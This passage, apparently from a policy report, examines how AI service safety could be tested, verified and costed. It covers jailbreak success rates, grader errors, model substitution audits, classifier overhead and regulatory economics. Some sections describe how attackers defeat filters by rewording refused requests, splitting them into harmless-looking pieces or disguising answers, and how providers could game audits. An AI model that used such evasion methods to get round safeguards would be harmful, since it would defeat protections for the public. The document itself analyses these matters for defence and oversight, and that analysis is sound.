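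Anthropic's routing fault began on 5 August, and the company deployed a fix on 4 September. Its evaluations did not detect the problem, and early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Serious misuse would be even harder to find through complaints, because someone who has obtained instructions for a weapon has no reason to report it. For the worst harms, evidence from live use also arrives too late to prevent them.

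### Attackers don't send random requests

The 3/n rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure, but an attacker who is refused rewrites the request, divides it into harmless-looking pieces or tries another approach. In Conley and Chang's tests, single prompts succeeded 2.74 percent of the time against GPT-5.4 and 2.19 percent against Claude Opus 4.5, while conversational attacks succeeded 24.68 and 11.16 percent of the time. All three Amazon Nova models had lower rates in conversations than with single prompts, so no fixed factor converts one rate into the other.

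These rates are for the underlying models, without the filters or special instructions of a finished product. They are also less precise than one would expect from 6,986 conversational attacks, because the attacks came from only 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model, and attacks within the same conversation are not independent.

Persistence matters even if the attacker learns nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

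1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 2.74 percent chance of success, an attacker has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. An attacker who learns from refusals should need fewer attempts, but repeating a request that the model consistently refuses may never work.

A reusable jailbreak is worse, because anyone who knows it can produce failures at will. A sample of 600,000 ordinary requests might not contain it, and the measured failure rate would be close to zero until someone published the method. So in addition to a test with ordinary traffic, skilled people need to try to defeat the safeguards and record how much time and money it takes, as FAR.AI did. They would have to repeat this for each distinct set of safeguards, since a method that fails against one plan's filters may work against another's.

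### Who grades 600,000 answers?

No one will read 600,000 answers for each configuration, so testers use another model or a program as the grader. Suppose the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. A configuration exactly at the limit would produce three real failures and about 600 false alarms in 600,000 trials. People could read those 600 answers, but across 240 configurations there would be 144,000 to read.

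Without that reading, the result would be useless, because false alarms alone would produce an apparent failure rate of 1,000 per million. Kadadekar's manual review rejected most of the apparent changes, which shows that false alarms are a real problem. But reviewing flagged answers corrects only overcounting and can't reveal failures that the grader missed.

Missed failures are harder to deal with. If the grader misses one in five, a tester needs 750,000 trials without a detected failure instead of 600,000, but making that correction requires knowing the miss rate. To find it by reading unflagged answers, someone would have to find failures among hundreds of thousands of harmless answers. Reading 10,000 of them without finding one shows only that the grader probably misses fewer than 300 failures per million unflagged answers, a bound 60 times the limit.

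A tester could instead mix known failures into the answers and count how many the grader catches. This would give a good estimate of the share of failures the grader catches only if the known failures resembled those in real use. A grader might catch every answer with obvious bomb-making instructions and still miss a subtly wrong dose in medical advice.

Testers also need to measure over-refusal and harmful answers at the same time and on the same configuration. Otherwise the provider could use a strict filter for the safety test and a looser one for the usefulness test. Measuring over-refusal adds little work because over-refusal is much more common than serious failure. If a service refuses 5 percent of legitimate requests, about 1,800 trials are enough to estimate that rate to within one percentage point.

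### Is the tested configuration the one on sale?

A configuration can pass and then change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to its coding agent, Claude Code, in March and April 2026:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. It explained this in a message inside the product, and most users kept the new default. It reversed the change on 7 April after complaints.
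- On 26 March, it changed the software so that a session idle for more than an hour would lose its older reasoning once. Because of a bug, the session kept losing reasoning at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal tests had found no problem, but a broader set later included one test on which performance fell by 3 percent.

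These changes affected coding quality, and Anthropic doesn't report any effect on safety. They didn't affect its API, so an inspector who tested the same models there would have seen none of the three problems, even though users of the coding agent had complained about them for weeks.

Only the change in effort was both deliberate and visible to users. A rule requiring providers to announce changes would have covered that change, and perhaps the new instruction, but it couldn't have covered a bug that Anthropic didn't know about.

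Reasoning effort is especially hard for a buyer to check. Sun and colleagues call it a *credence good*, an economist's term for something whose value buyers can't readily judge even after they receive it, such as a car repair that may not have been necessary. Knowing whether an answer is correct doesn't prove how hard the model thought. On one set of 89 tasks, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at extra-high effort, gaining five solutions and losing eight. Each task ran once at each level, so some of these changes were probably chance.

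*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) notes that most major providers show customers only a summary of the hidden reasoning, or none of it. A provider could therefore report more thinking than took place. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that a provider could also inflate the count in a subtler way, by padding the reasoning with irrelevant text. The token count would then be accurate but would be weak evidence of how carefully the model had considered a request.

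*CoIn* (2025) proposes that a trusted third party check how many hidden tokens were used and whether they are relevant to the answer. The method uses a hash tree, a set of linked digital fingerprints that makes later changes detectable. In experiments, its success rate in detecting inflated counts reached up to 94.7 percent. It is meant to prevent overcharging, but a safety inspector could use similar evidence to check whether a service sold as high effort did the extra thinking.

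### Can customers detect a swapped model?

An outsider has a better chance of detecting that a host has replaced the model altogether. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method from TokenRhythm Technologies, needs 200 requests and less than $0.16 in API charges. The auditor runs the advertised model separately and calculates how surprising each of the host's answers would be if that model had written it. The auditor then adjusts for anything that shifts all the answers together, such as a setting that makes the text more random, and flags the host if too many answers are still too surprising.

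The researchers tested this method on 26 services they classed as honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent for each. When a tenth of the answers came from a different model, the method detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 cases. But with the settings a typical user would have, it never detected an earlier Qwen model from the developer's own platform at that rate of substitution, though it caught the same model from another host 69 percent of the time.

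The method needs a copy of the advertised model, which rules out closed models. The researchers also designed it to ignore several changes they consider legitimate, including some changes in precision and the addition of default instructions. That is sensible for detecting fraud, but a safety inspector needs to know about those changes, since the quantisation experiments found that a different 4-bit version can refuse less.

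Ignoring such changes helps avoid false accusations of fraud. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) points out that new instructions or sampling settings can make an unchanged model look like a different one. A test that detects every relevant setting could therefore flag honest hosts.

For closed models, *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's service with the developer's official API, using clues such as factual errors that the model makes consistently. This doesn't require a copy of the model, but the official API has to be trustworthy. The comparison can therefore expose a dishonest reseller, but it can't show whether the developer has changed its own service.

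All of these checks can fail if a provider recognises the auditor and supplies a better configuration than other customers get. Auditors should buy access through ordinary accounts and mix test questions with normal work. Repeating the checks also helps catch a host that substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests.

### Which checks are feasible now?

Inspectors with legal powers could demand more than a customer sees. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many verification methods assume privileged access, which hosted services don't normally give. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) uses documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service to assess 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems while they run. Fifteen are "currently deployable", meaning at least one major provider already uses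 the underlying technology. The table covers those most relevant to proving which configuration a customer received.

| Check | What it could establish | Ansari's rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token and usage records | How much computation the provider billed, including hidden reasoning | Deployable | The provider supplies the figures |
| Account and request logs | Who sent which request, and when | Deployable | Some customers can opt out of data retention |
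| Evaluation reports | Which tests the provider says it ran, and the results | Deployable | Neither independent nor protected against tampering |
| Attestation from a secure enclave | Which model and software ran | Near-term, about 2 to 3 years | None of the four offers it through its model API |
| Certificate for each answer | Which model, input and secure environment produced that answer | Needs research, about 5 to 10 years | No provider has put it into production |
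| Zero-knowledge proof | That a stated computation produced the answer, without revealing the model | Needs research, about 5 to 10 years | Far too slow and expensive for the largest models |

A *secure enclave* is an isolated part of a computer that can produce cryptographic evidence of the code it is running. Enclaves already exist in commercial hardware, and Ansari attributes the delay to product decisions rather than missing technology. For a safety floor, the evidence would have to cover the filters and instructions as well as the model. It would then prove that the approved configuration ran, but someone would still have to test whether that configuration was safe.

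Most of Ansari's "deployable" ratings depend on the provider cooperating. Ansari considers uncooperative providers separately. Against a dishonest provider with moderate resources, only enclave attestation and signed tool calls rate as adequate, and the rating for attestation applies only if providers build it into their services. Against a state that runs its own systems, none of the 20 mechanisms is adequate and 17 are inadequate.

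The rating for signed tool calls may also be too high here. Anthropic and Google attach signatures that let their own systems confirm that a model's reasoning or tool call has not been altered. This can expose tampering by a reseller without the signing keys. But a developer that hosts its own model controls the keys, so its signature alone can't prove to a regulator that it used the approved settings.

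Ansari assigned the ratings, and a second person checked seven of the 20. They agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two, including signed tool calls, which the second person rated as less ready. The ratings are informed estimates, especially the forecasts of how many years a technology needs.

For now, the practical option is to combine records with inspections. The provider could record the model version, precision, effort, instructions, filters and tools for each request, and let an auditor compare a random sample with the list of approved configurations. The auditor could also buy the service anonymously and check that its own requests appear correctly in the records. This would catch most accidents and careless substitutions. A determined provider could still falsify the records, so penalties for fraud and protection for employees who report it would still be important.

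Logging reduces privacy. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, according to Ansari, but approved customers can choose to have no data retained. A regulator could keep that option and still require a record of the settings, which doesn't have to contain the user's message. The regulator could then check whether a filter was on, but not whether it worked.

### When to test again

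If providers had to run another 600,000 trials after every edit to a model's instructions, they would either stop improving their services or hide small changes. A regulator could instead require different tests for different changes, as in this possible schedule.

| Event | Test |
|---|---|
| New model, precision or powerful tool | Full test of the affected configurations |
| New default effort, instructions or filter | Paired comparison on difficult requests, then gradual release |
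| New hardware, serving software or batch settings | Same requests before and after, including ordinary questions as a control |
| Newly discovered jailbreak | Attack test on every set of safeguards it might defeat |
| No known change | Small continuous tests and a full test at fixed intervals |

Parts of this schedule resemble what companies and researchers already recommend. After the problems with Claude Code, Anthropic decided to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions), and to gradually release any change that might reduce the model's intelligence. Kadadekar recommends new safety tests whenever a change in deployment alters how the model runs.

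Conley and Chang suggest holding back a release if the attack success rate rises by 3 percentage points in any of the areas where models are weakest. That threshold suits difficult prompts, where failures are common. In ordinary traffic, a 3-point increase would mean 30,000 more failures per million requests, far above the limit in the example.

No list of triggers will include everything that matters. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic between servers made its 2025 routing fault much worse, and the company didn't immediately connect the change with the rise in complaints. It has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. Several harmless-looking edits can also combine badly, as the instruction to keep answers short did with other changes to Claude Code's prompt. A full test at fixed intervals would cover their combined effect, even if each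 edit had been too small to trigger a test.

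## What does meeting a minimum cost, and who pays?

The tests in that schedule cost money, and so do the safeguards they examine. Some costs recur with every request: filters, extra reasoning, monitoring, delay, and legitimate requests blocked by mistake. Others, such as testing, audits and the staff who run them, stay much the same whether a service has a thousand users or a hundred million. Recurring costs are the greater burden for services with low prices, while fixed costs are the greater burden for services with few customers. These are often different companies, because a cheap service can have very many customers.

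### Costs that recur with every request

Anthropic has published the overhead of successive versions of one filter that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 from free and paying users. According to Anthropic's announcement, that increase was not statistically significant.

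The first version of Constitutional Classifiers checked questions and answers separately, and attackers learned to disguise an answer so that it looked harmless on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced it with a filter that reads the answer together with the question. This filter was harder to fool but needed 50 percent more computation. To reduce that, they first had a small model screen all traffic and pass about a tenth of it to the larger filter. They then replaced the small model with a *probe*, a simple calculation on the internal state that the guarded model already produces.

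| Filter | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Share of live traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of question and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One large filter for both | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small model, then large filter | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then large filter | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The small screening model used about a third as much computing per exchange as the large filter, but it ran on every exchange. For every 100 exchanges, screening used as much computing as 33 full checks, while the second stage made only 10, so screening accounted for 77 percent of the total. Screening with a probe instead eliminated almost all of that computing. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate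 filter model with 4 billion parameters.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add roughly 1 percent to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.0, one of Anthropic's largest models. The table supports this, since 3.5 percent of 23.7 percent is 0.8 percent. The percentage would be higher for a cheap model, because the second-stage filter would stay the same size while the model it guards would be smaller. If the model were no larger than the filter and the same 5.5 percent of traffic reached the second stage, the overhead could be as much as 5.5 percent.

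The improvement in refusals is less certain than the saving in computing. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but the 0.38 comes from the small 2025 sample. On live traffic, the older design refused 0.073 percent, so the drop was about a third. The security evidence is also thin, because the last row is based on one weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. Still, there is no sign in these results that the filter that uses less computing is weaker.

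Other safeguards cost more. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that reasons about whether content breaks a written policy. In some launches, this kind of reasoning took up to 16 percent of total computing, which adds up to 19 percent to the computing used for everything else. OpenAI often starts a launch with stricter policies and relies heavily on this reasoning, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks.

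A provider can also buy the checking. OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page lists the smaller of the two models OpenAI released for this purpose at $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. If the checker reads the 1,261-token exchange from the earlier example and a 1,000-token policy, then writes 300 tokens of reasoning, the check costs about 0.026 cents. That is 2 percent of what the invented provider charges for the exchange on Standard, but 21 percent of what it charges on Economy.

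The same arithmetic applies to any safeguard with a fixed cost per token. The next table uses a hypothetical safeguard that costs $0.05 per million tokens.

| Price of the service per million tokens | Added cost as a share of the price |
|---|---|
| $0.10 | 50% |
| $1 (Economy) | 5% |
| $10 (Standard) | 0.5% |
| $20 | 0.25% |

Extra reasoning is different because the customer pays for it at the model's own rate, so it raises the cost of cheap and expensive services by a similar percentage. In tests by Fu and colleagues, moving gpt-oss-20b from low to medium reasoning effort made it safer and added about 1,600 characters, or perhaps 400 tokens. That would lengthen the 1,261-token exchange by almost a third, whatever the model's price.

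Checking answers for safety before sending them makes users wait, and providers can avoid some of this delay by checking afterward. OpenAI does this in some circumstances and can still intervene if the check finds something unsafe. Intervening after the answer is sent works better for an agent halfway through a long task than for a dangerous recipe, which the user may already have copied.

Wrongly blocked requests can easily cost more than the computing a safeguard uses. If every request on Economy is as long as the sample exchange, the $0.05 safeguard costs about $3,150 a day in computing. If it also wrongly blocks 0.05 percent of requests, 25,000 legitimate requests a day go unanswered. Even at $1 each in lost time and goodwill, they cost $25,000 a day, about eight times as much as the computing.

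### Fixed costs

In a second invented example, a safety test costs $200,000. That is 20 percent of a year's revenue for a product that brings in $1 million, and 0.02 percent for one that brings in $1 billion.

The amount is plausible for a serious attack test. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that people spent 1,736 hours attacking the final filter. At an assumed $100 an hour, that labour alone would cost about $174,000, and it would test only one set of safeguards against one group of dangers. Automated trials are much cheaper. Running 600,000 requests at list price would cost about $760 on Economy and $7,600 on Standard, not including the cost of checking the answers.

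Economy and Standard each take in about $63,000 a day, because Economy has ten times the requests at a tenth of the price. A $200,000 test would therefore take just under 1 percent of each service's annual revenue, while the per-token filter would take ten times as large a share of Economy's revenue as of Standard's. A small specialist company that charges $20 per million tokens could easily afford the filter but struggle to pay for the test.

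A company can lower its fixed costs by offering fewer configurations, since each distinct set of safeguards needs its own attack test. Several small companies could also share the expense by using the same tested configuration from one host, though each company's own instructions and tools would still need checking.

### Absorb the cost, raise the price or withdraw

Suppose Economy costs $0.90 per million tokens to run and sells for $1. If the provider absorbed the cost of the $0.05 safeguard, its profit would halve. If it raised the price to $1.05 instead, it would still earn $0.10 per million tokens, so raising the price would be more profitable as long as usage fell by less than half.

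Whether that many customers leave depends largely on whether competitors face the same rule. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites short-run estimates in which a 1 percent price increase reduces the use of language-model tokens by slightly more than 1 percent. At that rate, a 5 percent increase would reduce Economy's use by only a little over 5 percent. The drop may be larger over a longer period, and much larger if only one provider raises its price.

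Customers of open-weight models have especially good alternatives. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* found hosts selling the same model at prices that differed by a factor of up to 8.8. The more expensive hosts were consistently faster, but price had no stable relationship with accuracy. A host that voluntarily adopted a costly safeguard might therefore have to absorb the expense, whereas a minimum that applied to every host would be more likely to raise prices.

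A provider may also subsidise a cheap service. If Economy cost $0.97 to run, adding the safeguard would change a profit of 3 cents per million tokens to a loss of 2 cents, or about $1,260 a day. The provider might accept that loss, which equals 2 percent of Standard's revenue, if enough Economy customers later moved to Standard. A free service already depends on money from elsewhere. Its provider could keep covering the cost, show advertisements, reduce the number of free messages or start charging.

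Withdrawing a service makes sense when customers won't pay the higher price and the service brings no other benefit. Fixed costs can also make withdrawal sensible. A product with $1 million in annual revenue and $100,000 in profit would lose $100,000 in a year when it had to pay for the $200,000 test. To break even that year, it would have to raise its price by 10 percent without losing any customers.

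### Spending more on risky requests

A provider can avoid much of the expense by checking some requests more carefully than others. If a first screen costs a per million tokens, a full check costs b, and the screen sends a share f of the traffic to the full check, the average cost is

a + f × b.

If a hypothetical screen costs $0.002 and sends 5.5 percent of traffic on to the $0.05 safeguard for a full check, the average cost is $0.00475. For the $0.10 service, the added cost is then less than 5 percent instead of 50 percent.

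Abbas and colleagues argue that such a system should consider how bad a failure would be as well as how difficult the request is. They would also let it move a request to a more careful path after the model has started, for instance when the evidence conflicts. They count retries and human review in the cost of a request, so a cheap model that often needs both can cost more per finished task than an expensive one.

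As with routing sensitive conversations, a dangerous request that the screen misses never reaches the full check. Suppose the screen sends 95 percent of dangerous requests to the full check, which catches 99 percent of those. The system then misses about 6 percent, compared with 1 percent if the full check saw every request. Attackers also have a reason to focus on the screen. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their small screening model low enough to flag the vast majority of their known attacks. They could tolerate the false alarms because a flagged request got a second check rather than a refusal.

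If the system rates a harmless request as dangerous, the user may get worse service. OpenAI warns on its *Cyber Safety* page that it may reroute legitimate security work to GPT-5.2, an older model, when automated detection mistakes that work for misuse. OpenAI expects this to affect a very small portion of traffic, but the affected users are likely to be security professionals, who have the most use for the stronger model.

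The provider-routing study tested how several kinds of error affected its system, FACET, which estimates which hosts answer accurately, not which requests are dangerous. FACET uses a cheap host for a type of task only after that host has done well on it, and otherwise uses a trusted one. When the researchers mislabelled a third of the tasks, 4.72 percent of answers came from hosts below the quality standard, compared with none when the labels were correct. When they made a fifth of the quality scores randomly wrong, FACET sent 95 to 97 percent of traffic to the trusted host, which protected quality but lost most of the saving. Scores that consistently favoured a weak host were a greater risk, because FACET could then approve that host. A safety router with a similar fallback would also need independent checks for systematic errors.

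### The cost of avoiding one failure

The same study gives a way to decide whether extra protection is worth its price. Its break-even value is

λ* = extra cost ÷ number of below-standard answers avoided.

The more careful policy is the better choice if avoiding one below-standard answer is worth more than λ*, the extra cost of doing so. FACET cost $568 more than continuing to use the hosts that once looked best and gave 733 fewer below-standard answers, or about $0.78 for each one avoided. Compared with SW-UCB, a method that keeps learning from recent results, FACET cost an extra $9.08 per below-standard answer avoided, about 17 times the price of an ordinary query. The extra cost was lowest, at $0.40, compared with a policy that retested every host at regular intervals, because that policy already cost nearly as much as FACET.

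The standard in this study concerns accuracy on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming, not harm. The formula can be adapted to serious failures if the extra cost includes blocked requests. Suppose the $0.05 safeguard reduces Economy's serious failures from 300 to 100 a day. The computing costs $3,150 a day and the blocked requests cost $25,000, so each avoided failure costs about $141. That is worth paying if a failure causes a loss of $1,000, as in the earlier example. If the safeguard avoided only 20 failures a day, each avoided failure would cost about $1,400, which is more than the loss it prevents.

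The provider may reach a different answer because it pays for the computing, while other people may suffer the harm. If it expects to bear only $100 of each $1,000 loss, through lawsuits or lost customers, it has no financial reason to spend $141 to prevent that loss, but a minimum standard would require it to.

### Should customers or research give up the computing?

A company whose chips are all in use can't immediately buy more computing, so any extra computing for safety must come from some other activity. Gan models this choice for safety research, which is meant to make future AI models less dangerous, but doesn't cover the filters on a particular service.

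It follows one AI company through an 18-month period of rapid progress. The main assumptions are:

- The company starts with 50 percent of its computing in capability research, which makes models more powerful, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers.
- Without a change, there is a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI. Gan takes this figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also tests 25 percent.
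- Half of the initial rate of safety learning needs no dedicated computing. The other half grows with the square root of the share spent on it.
- The value customers receive also grows with the square root of their computing, so each further cut hurts them more.
- A regulator limits customers' losses to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received in the period, and the delay to any advance in capability to 12 months.

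If customers give up the computing, safety research's share of it can rise from 5 to 14.8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 58 percent. Using more of that computing early lowers the chance to 51 percent, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger.

If the computing is taken from capability research instead, progress slows and safety researchers have more time. At the margin, this reduces the total hazard by 25 percent more for the same amount of computing. But customers lose too, because they wait longer for better models and for the computing freed when the research is finished.

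The cheaper source depends on how much of that computing customers can eventually use. In the customer-funded case they have 35.2 percent during the period. If their share then rises to c, the value they receive at that point rises by a proportion of

√(c ÷ 0.352) − 1.

If c is 95 percent, the gain is 64 percent, and delaying it is expensive. If c is 45 percent, the gain is 13 percent. The break-even point is a c of 63.5 percent, where the gain is 34 percent. Customers are the cheaper source of money above that point, but below it some should come from research too.

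This result depends on the assumptions. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of the computing, slowing it a little causes so little delay that research becomes the cheaper source, whatever customers can use later. Gan cites Anthropic's accounts, in which at least 73 percent of computing expenditure in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That suggests research is the cheaper source, but the 73 percent also includes free users, internal use and safety work, so research's share could be below 64 percent. The estimates of how customers respond to token prices also suggest that research is cheaper, because under Gan's pricing assumption they imply that the value of extra computing to customers diminishes quickly.

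The model doesn't include prices or a competitor that reacts, so it can't predict what would happen to a subscription fee. It does show that customers can bear some of the burden of meeting a minimum even if their current share of computing is protected, because they may have to wait longer for better AI models.

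## Can a minimum standard make AI less safe?

A safety rule can change how companies behave, including companies it doesn't cover. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical game to show that a weak minimum standard can lead to a less safe product than no standard at all. This happens only when the rule falls mainly on the company that adapts an AI model, and only for a limited range of standards. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work in July 2026, and Gizmodo reported it under the headline *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026), which is too broad because it omits these conditions.

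### A developer and a specialist

The game has two firms. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for one market, for example to summarise doctors' notes. They act in a fixed order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The developer brings the technology to a safety level b₀, or walks away.
3. The specialist raises the level to b₁, or walks away. It cannot lower it.
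4. The product earns revenue. The developer receives a share d, and the specialist keeps the rest.

If either firm walks away, there is no product and both earn nothing. Otherwise their utilities, or net gains, are

developer: d × r × b₁ − c₀ × b₀²

specialist: (1 − d) × r × b₁ − c₁ × (b₁ − b₀)²,

where r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of providing it. Because the costs are squared, each further improvement costs more than the last.

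Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. Without a rule, the specialist raises the product's safety level by 0.25, because any further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer contributes 0.25 for the same reason, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.50.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.40, which the product already exceeds. The developer can respond by investing nothing and leaving the specialist to reach 0.40 alone. Reaching 0.40 costs the specialist 0.16, less than its revenue of 0.20, so it stays in the market. The developer also receives 0.20, at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before. It therefore invests nothing, and final safety falls to 0.40.

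| Minimum standard | Developer invests | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's utility | Specialist's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With equal shares, a standard for the specialist alone makes the product less safe if it lies between 0.375 and 0.50. Below 0.375 it changes nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saved. Between 0.50 and 2 it makes the product safer. Above 2, the firms can't both cover their costs, and the product disappears.

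A standard of 1 for the specialist alone therefore achieves the same safety as standards for both firms. The developer invests just enough to keep the specialist in the market, and keeps all the gain. In practice, any cost missing from the game, such as an audit fee, would push the specialist out.

Standards of 0.5 and 1 leave both firms better off than they would be without regulation. The firms could in principle agree to these investments themselves, but the specialist moves last and would gain by investing less than it promised. The developer knows this, so it invests less too. A rule that binds both firms lets the developer rely on the specialist's promise.

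### Does bargaining prevent the problem?

The example fixes the revenue share at one half, but Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the version of the game with safety alone, some weak standard for the specialist backfires whenever each firm receives part of the revenue. The range of such standards shrinks as the developer's share falls. If the example's other numbers stay the same, the range is d ÷ 4 wide for any developer's share d up to one half.

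The standard of 0.40 need not backfire if the firms can agree on a new revenue split after the regulator announces the rule. If the developer's share is d, investing nothing would lose it 0.10 × d in revenue and save it d² ÷ 4. With a share just below 40 percent, it therefore prefers to keep investing, and final safety stays at 0.50. The firms' combined utility is then about 0.37, compared with 0.24 under the equal split, so they have good reason to renegotiate.

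Bargaining doesn't remove the effect altogether. Laufer and colleagues work through an example with a standard of 0.49, in which the firms choose the revenue share that maximises their combined utility. The developer receives almost 88 percent of the revenue and invests 0.245, and the final level is 0.49, still just below 0.50. They also simulated 49,686 games under three theories of how firms bargain, and found standards that backfired under all three.

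In June 2025, Laufer and colleagues extended the proof to firms that invest in both safety and performance. If both firms would do so without regulation, some weak standard backfires. This can happen even when safety makes performance more expensive, for example because a cautious model refuses useful requests, unless the conflict is so severe that a firm would rather invest in only one of them. In their simulations, the backfiring standard is just below the safety level of the finished product. The formal statement instead puts it just below what the developer alone would invest in safety without regulation. This is probably a mistake, because in the worked example that standard would be just below 0.25 and have no effect.

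The effect does not occur when the regulator covers only the developer. It also can't occur if the firms would have invested nothing in safety anyway.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

The game assumes that a safer product earns more money, but there is some evidence against this from the car industry. Arbel (2026) notes in *Catalytic Regulation* that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956, as part of a safety campaign that failed to give it a competitive edge. If customers won't pay for safety, companies have little safety to cut back, and a minimum standard is less likely to backfire. The risk of backfiring should be greater for products whose buyers already demand safety, such as hospital software, than for products that mainly harm people other than the customer.

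The result also assumes perfect compliance. Under the standard of 0.40, the specialist could cheat by adding only the 0.25 it would have chosen without a standard. Its utility would rise from 0.04 to 0.0625, so it would cheat unless the expected penalty exceeded 0.0225. If the developer had already cut its own investment to zero, final safety would be 0.25, half the unregulated level. But a developer that expected cheating would earn more by continuing to invest. Weak enforcement could therefore make the problem worse if the developer doesn't expect cheating, or prevent it if the developer does.

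The game also treats safety as one number, so the specialist can replace whatever the developer leaves out, which is often unrealistic. Laufer writes in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East) that a firm adapting a model can't easily identify weaknesses it inherits. A medical software company can check summaries against patient records, but it may have no way to repair a model that is easy to jailbreak. If the standard covers only what the specialist can check, the developer's cuts to safety could go unnoticed. Laufer and colleagues also note research in which adapting a model weakened its safety, a possibility their game rules out.

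The basic game can't show whether a cheap service should meet the same standard as an expensive one, because it has one product, no customers and no competing firms, and neither firm sets a price. The mechanism also needs two firms, so it doesn't apply when one company develops the model, hosts it and sells both Standard and Economy, but it does apply when a company builds a cheap app on another company's model. In that case, the game supports a minimum standard for the model as supplied as well as for the finished app.

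*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) includes prices in a game with one developer and two competing specialists. When competition lowers the specialists' prices, each earns less from improving its product and may invest less in doing so. In this model, policies that encourage price competition benefit consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Qian and colleagues study general quality, not safety, and the policies they compare don't include a minimum standard. Still, their result suggests that a company in a competitive market with low prices may have less reason to improve its product voluntarily.

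### When does a floor raise quality above the minimum?

In 1979, the economist Hayne Leland examined markets in which buyers can't tell good quality from bad. Buyers in these markets pay a price that reflects average quality, which drives out the better sellers and lowers the average. A minimum standard removes the worst sellers, and Leland found that this increases welfare in some markets but not all. A standard is more likely to help when quality is cheap to provide, according to a summary by the blog Healthcare Economist.

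Buyers of AI services are in a similar position, since they can't see a model's precision or check how much reasoning it did. But that alone doesn't justify a standard. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger changed Leland's assumption about what suppliers give up by entering the market, and found that quality was no longer generally too low. Leland also warned that an industry that writes its own standard is likely to set it too high, which can benefit existing firms by keeping competitors out.

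Certification may be better than a minimum standard, because it informs buyers without banning the cheaper product. It works best when the buyer bears the risk, since a label on an image generator doesn't protect a woman whose photograph someone else alters.

A minimum can also improve products that already exceed it. In a model published by Uri Ronnen in 1991, two firms choose the quality of their products and then compete on price. When a standard forces the cheaper product to improve, the other firm raises the quality of its own product to keep it distinct. The gap still narrows, so the firms compete harder on price.

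The next table gives an invented example of this kind. Consumers are spread evenly from those who don't care about quality to those who care a lot. The cost of developing a product rises with the square of its quality, and serving each customer costs nothing.

| | No standard | Minimum of 80 | Minimum of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the cheap product | 48 | 80 | Withdrawn |
| Quality of the expensive product | 253 | 260 | 250 |
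| Share of consumers who buy either | 79% | 81% | 50% |

A modest difference in the minimum standard can determine whether consumers gain or lose. At a minimum of 80, both products improve, the expensive one becomes about 10 percent cheaper, and more people buy. At 100, the cheap product can no longer cover its development cost, so its maker leaves the market. The remaining firm then raises its price by about 16 percent and slightly lowers its product's quality, and more than a third of the original buyers no longer buy a product.

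This example is more favourable to minimum standards than many AI markets would be. It assumes that buyers can see quality and value it, but buyers of AI services often can't observe safety, and much of the harm may fall on others. An expensive service has little reason to become even safer if customers don't notice. The example also leaves out safeguards that add to the cost of every request.

### Users move to systems outside the rule

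If a standard makes covered services more expensive or restrictive, some users may switch to open-weight models that nobody monitors. Suppose a standard lowers a service's rate of serious failures from p₀ to p₁, and a share m of its requests moves to a system with failure rate u. Total failures fall only if

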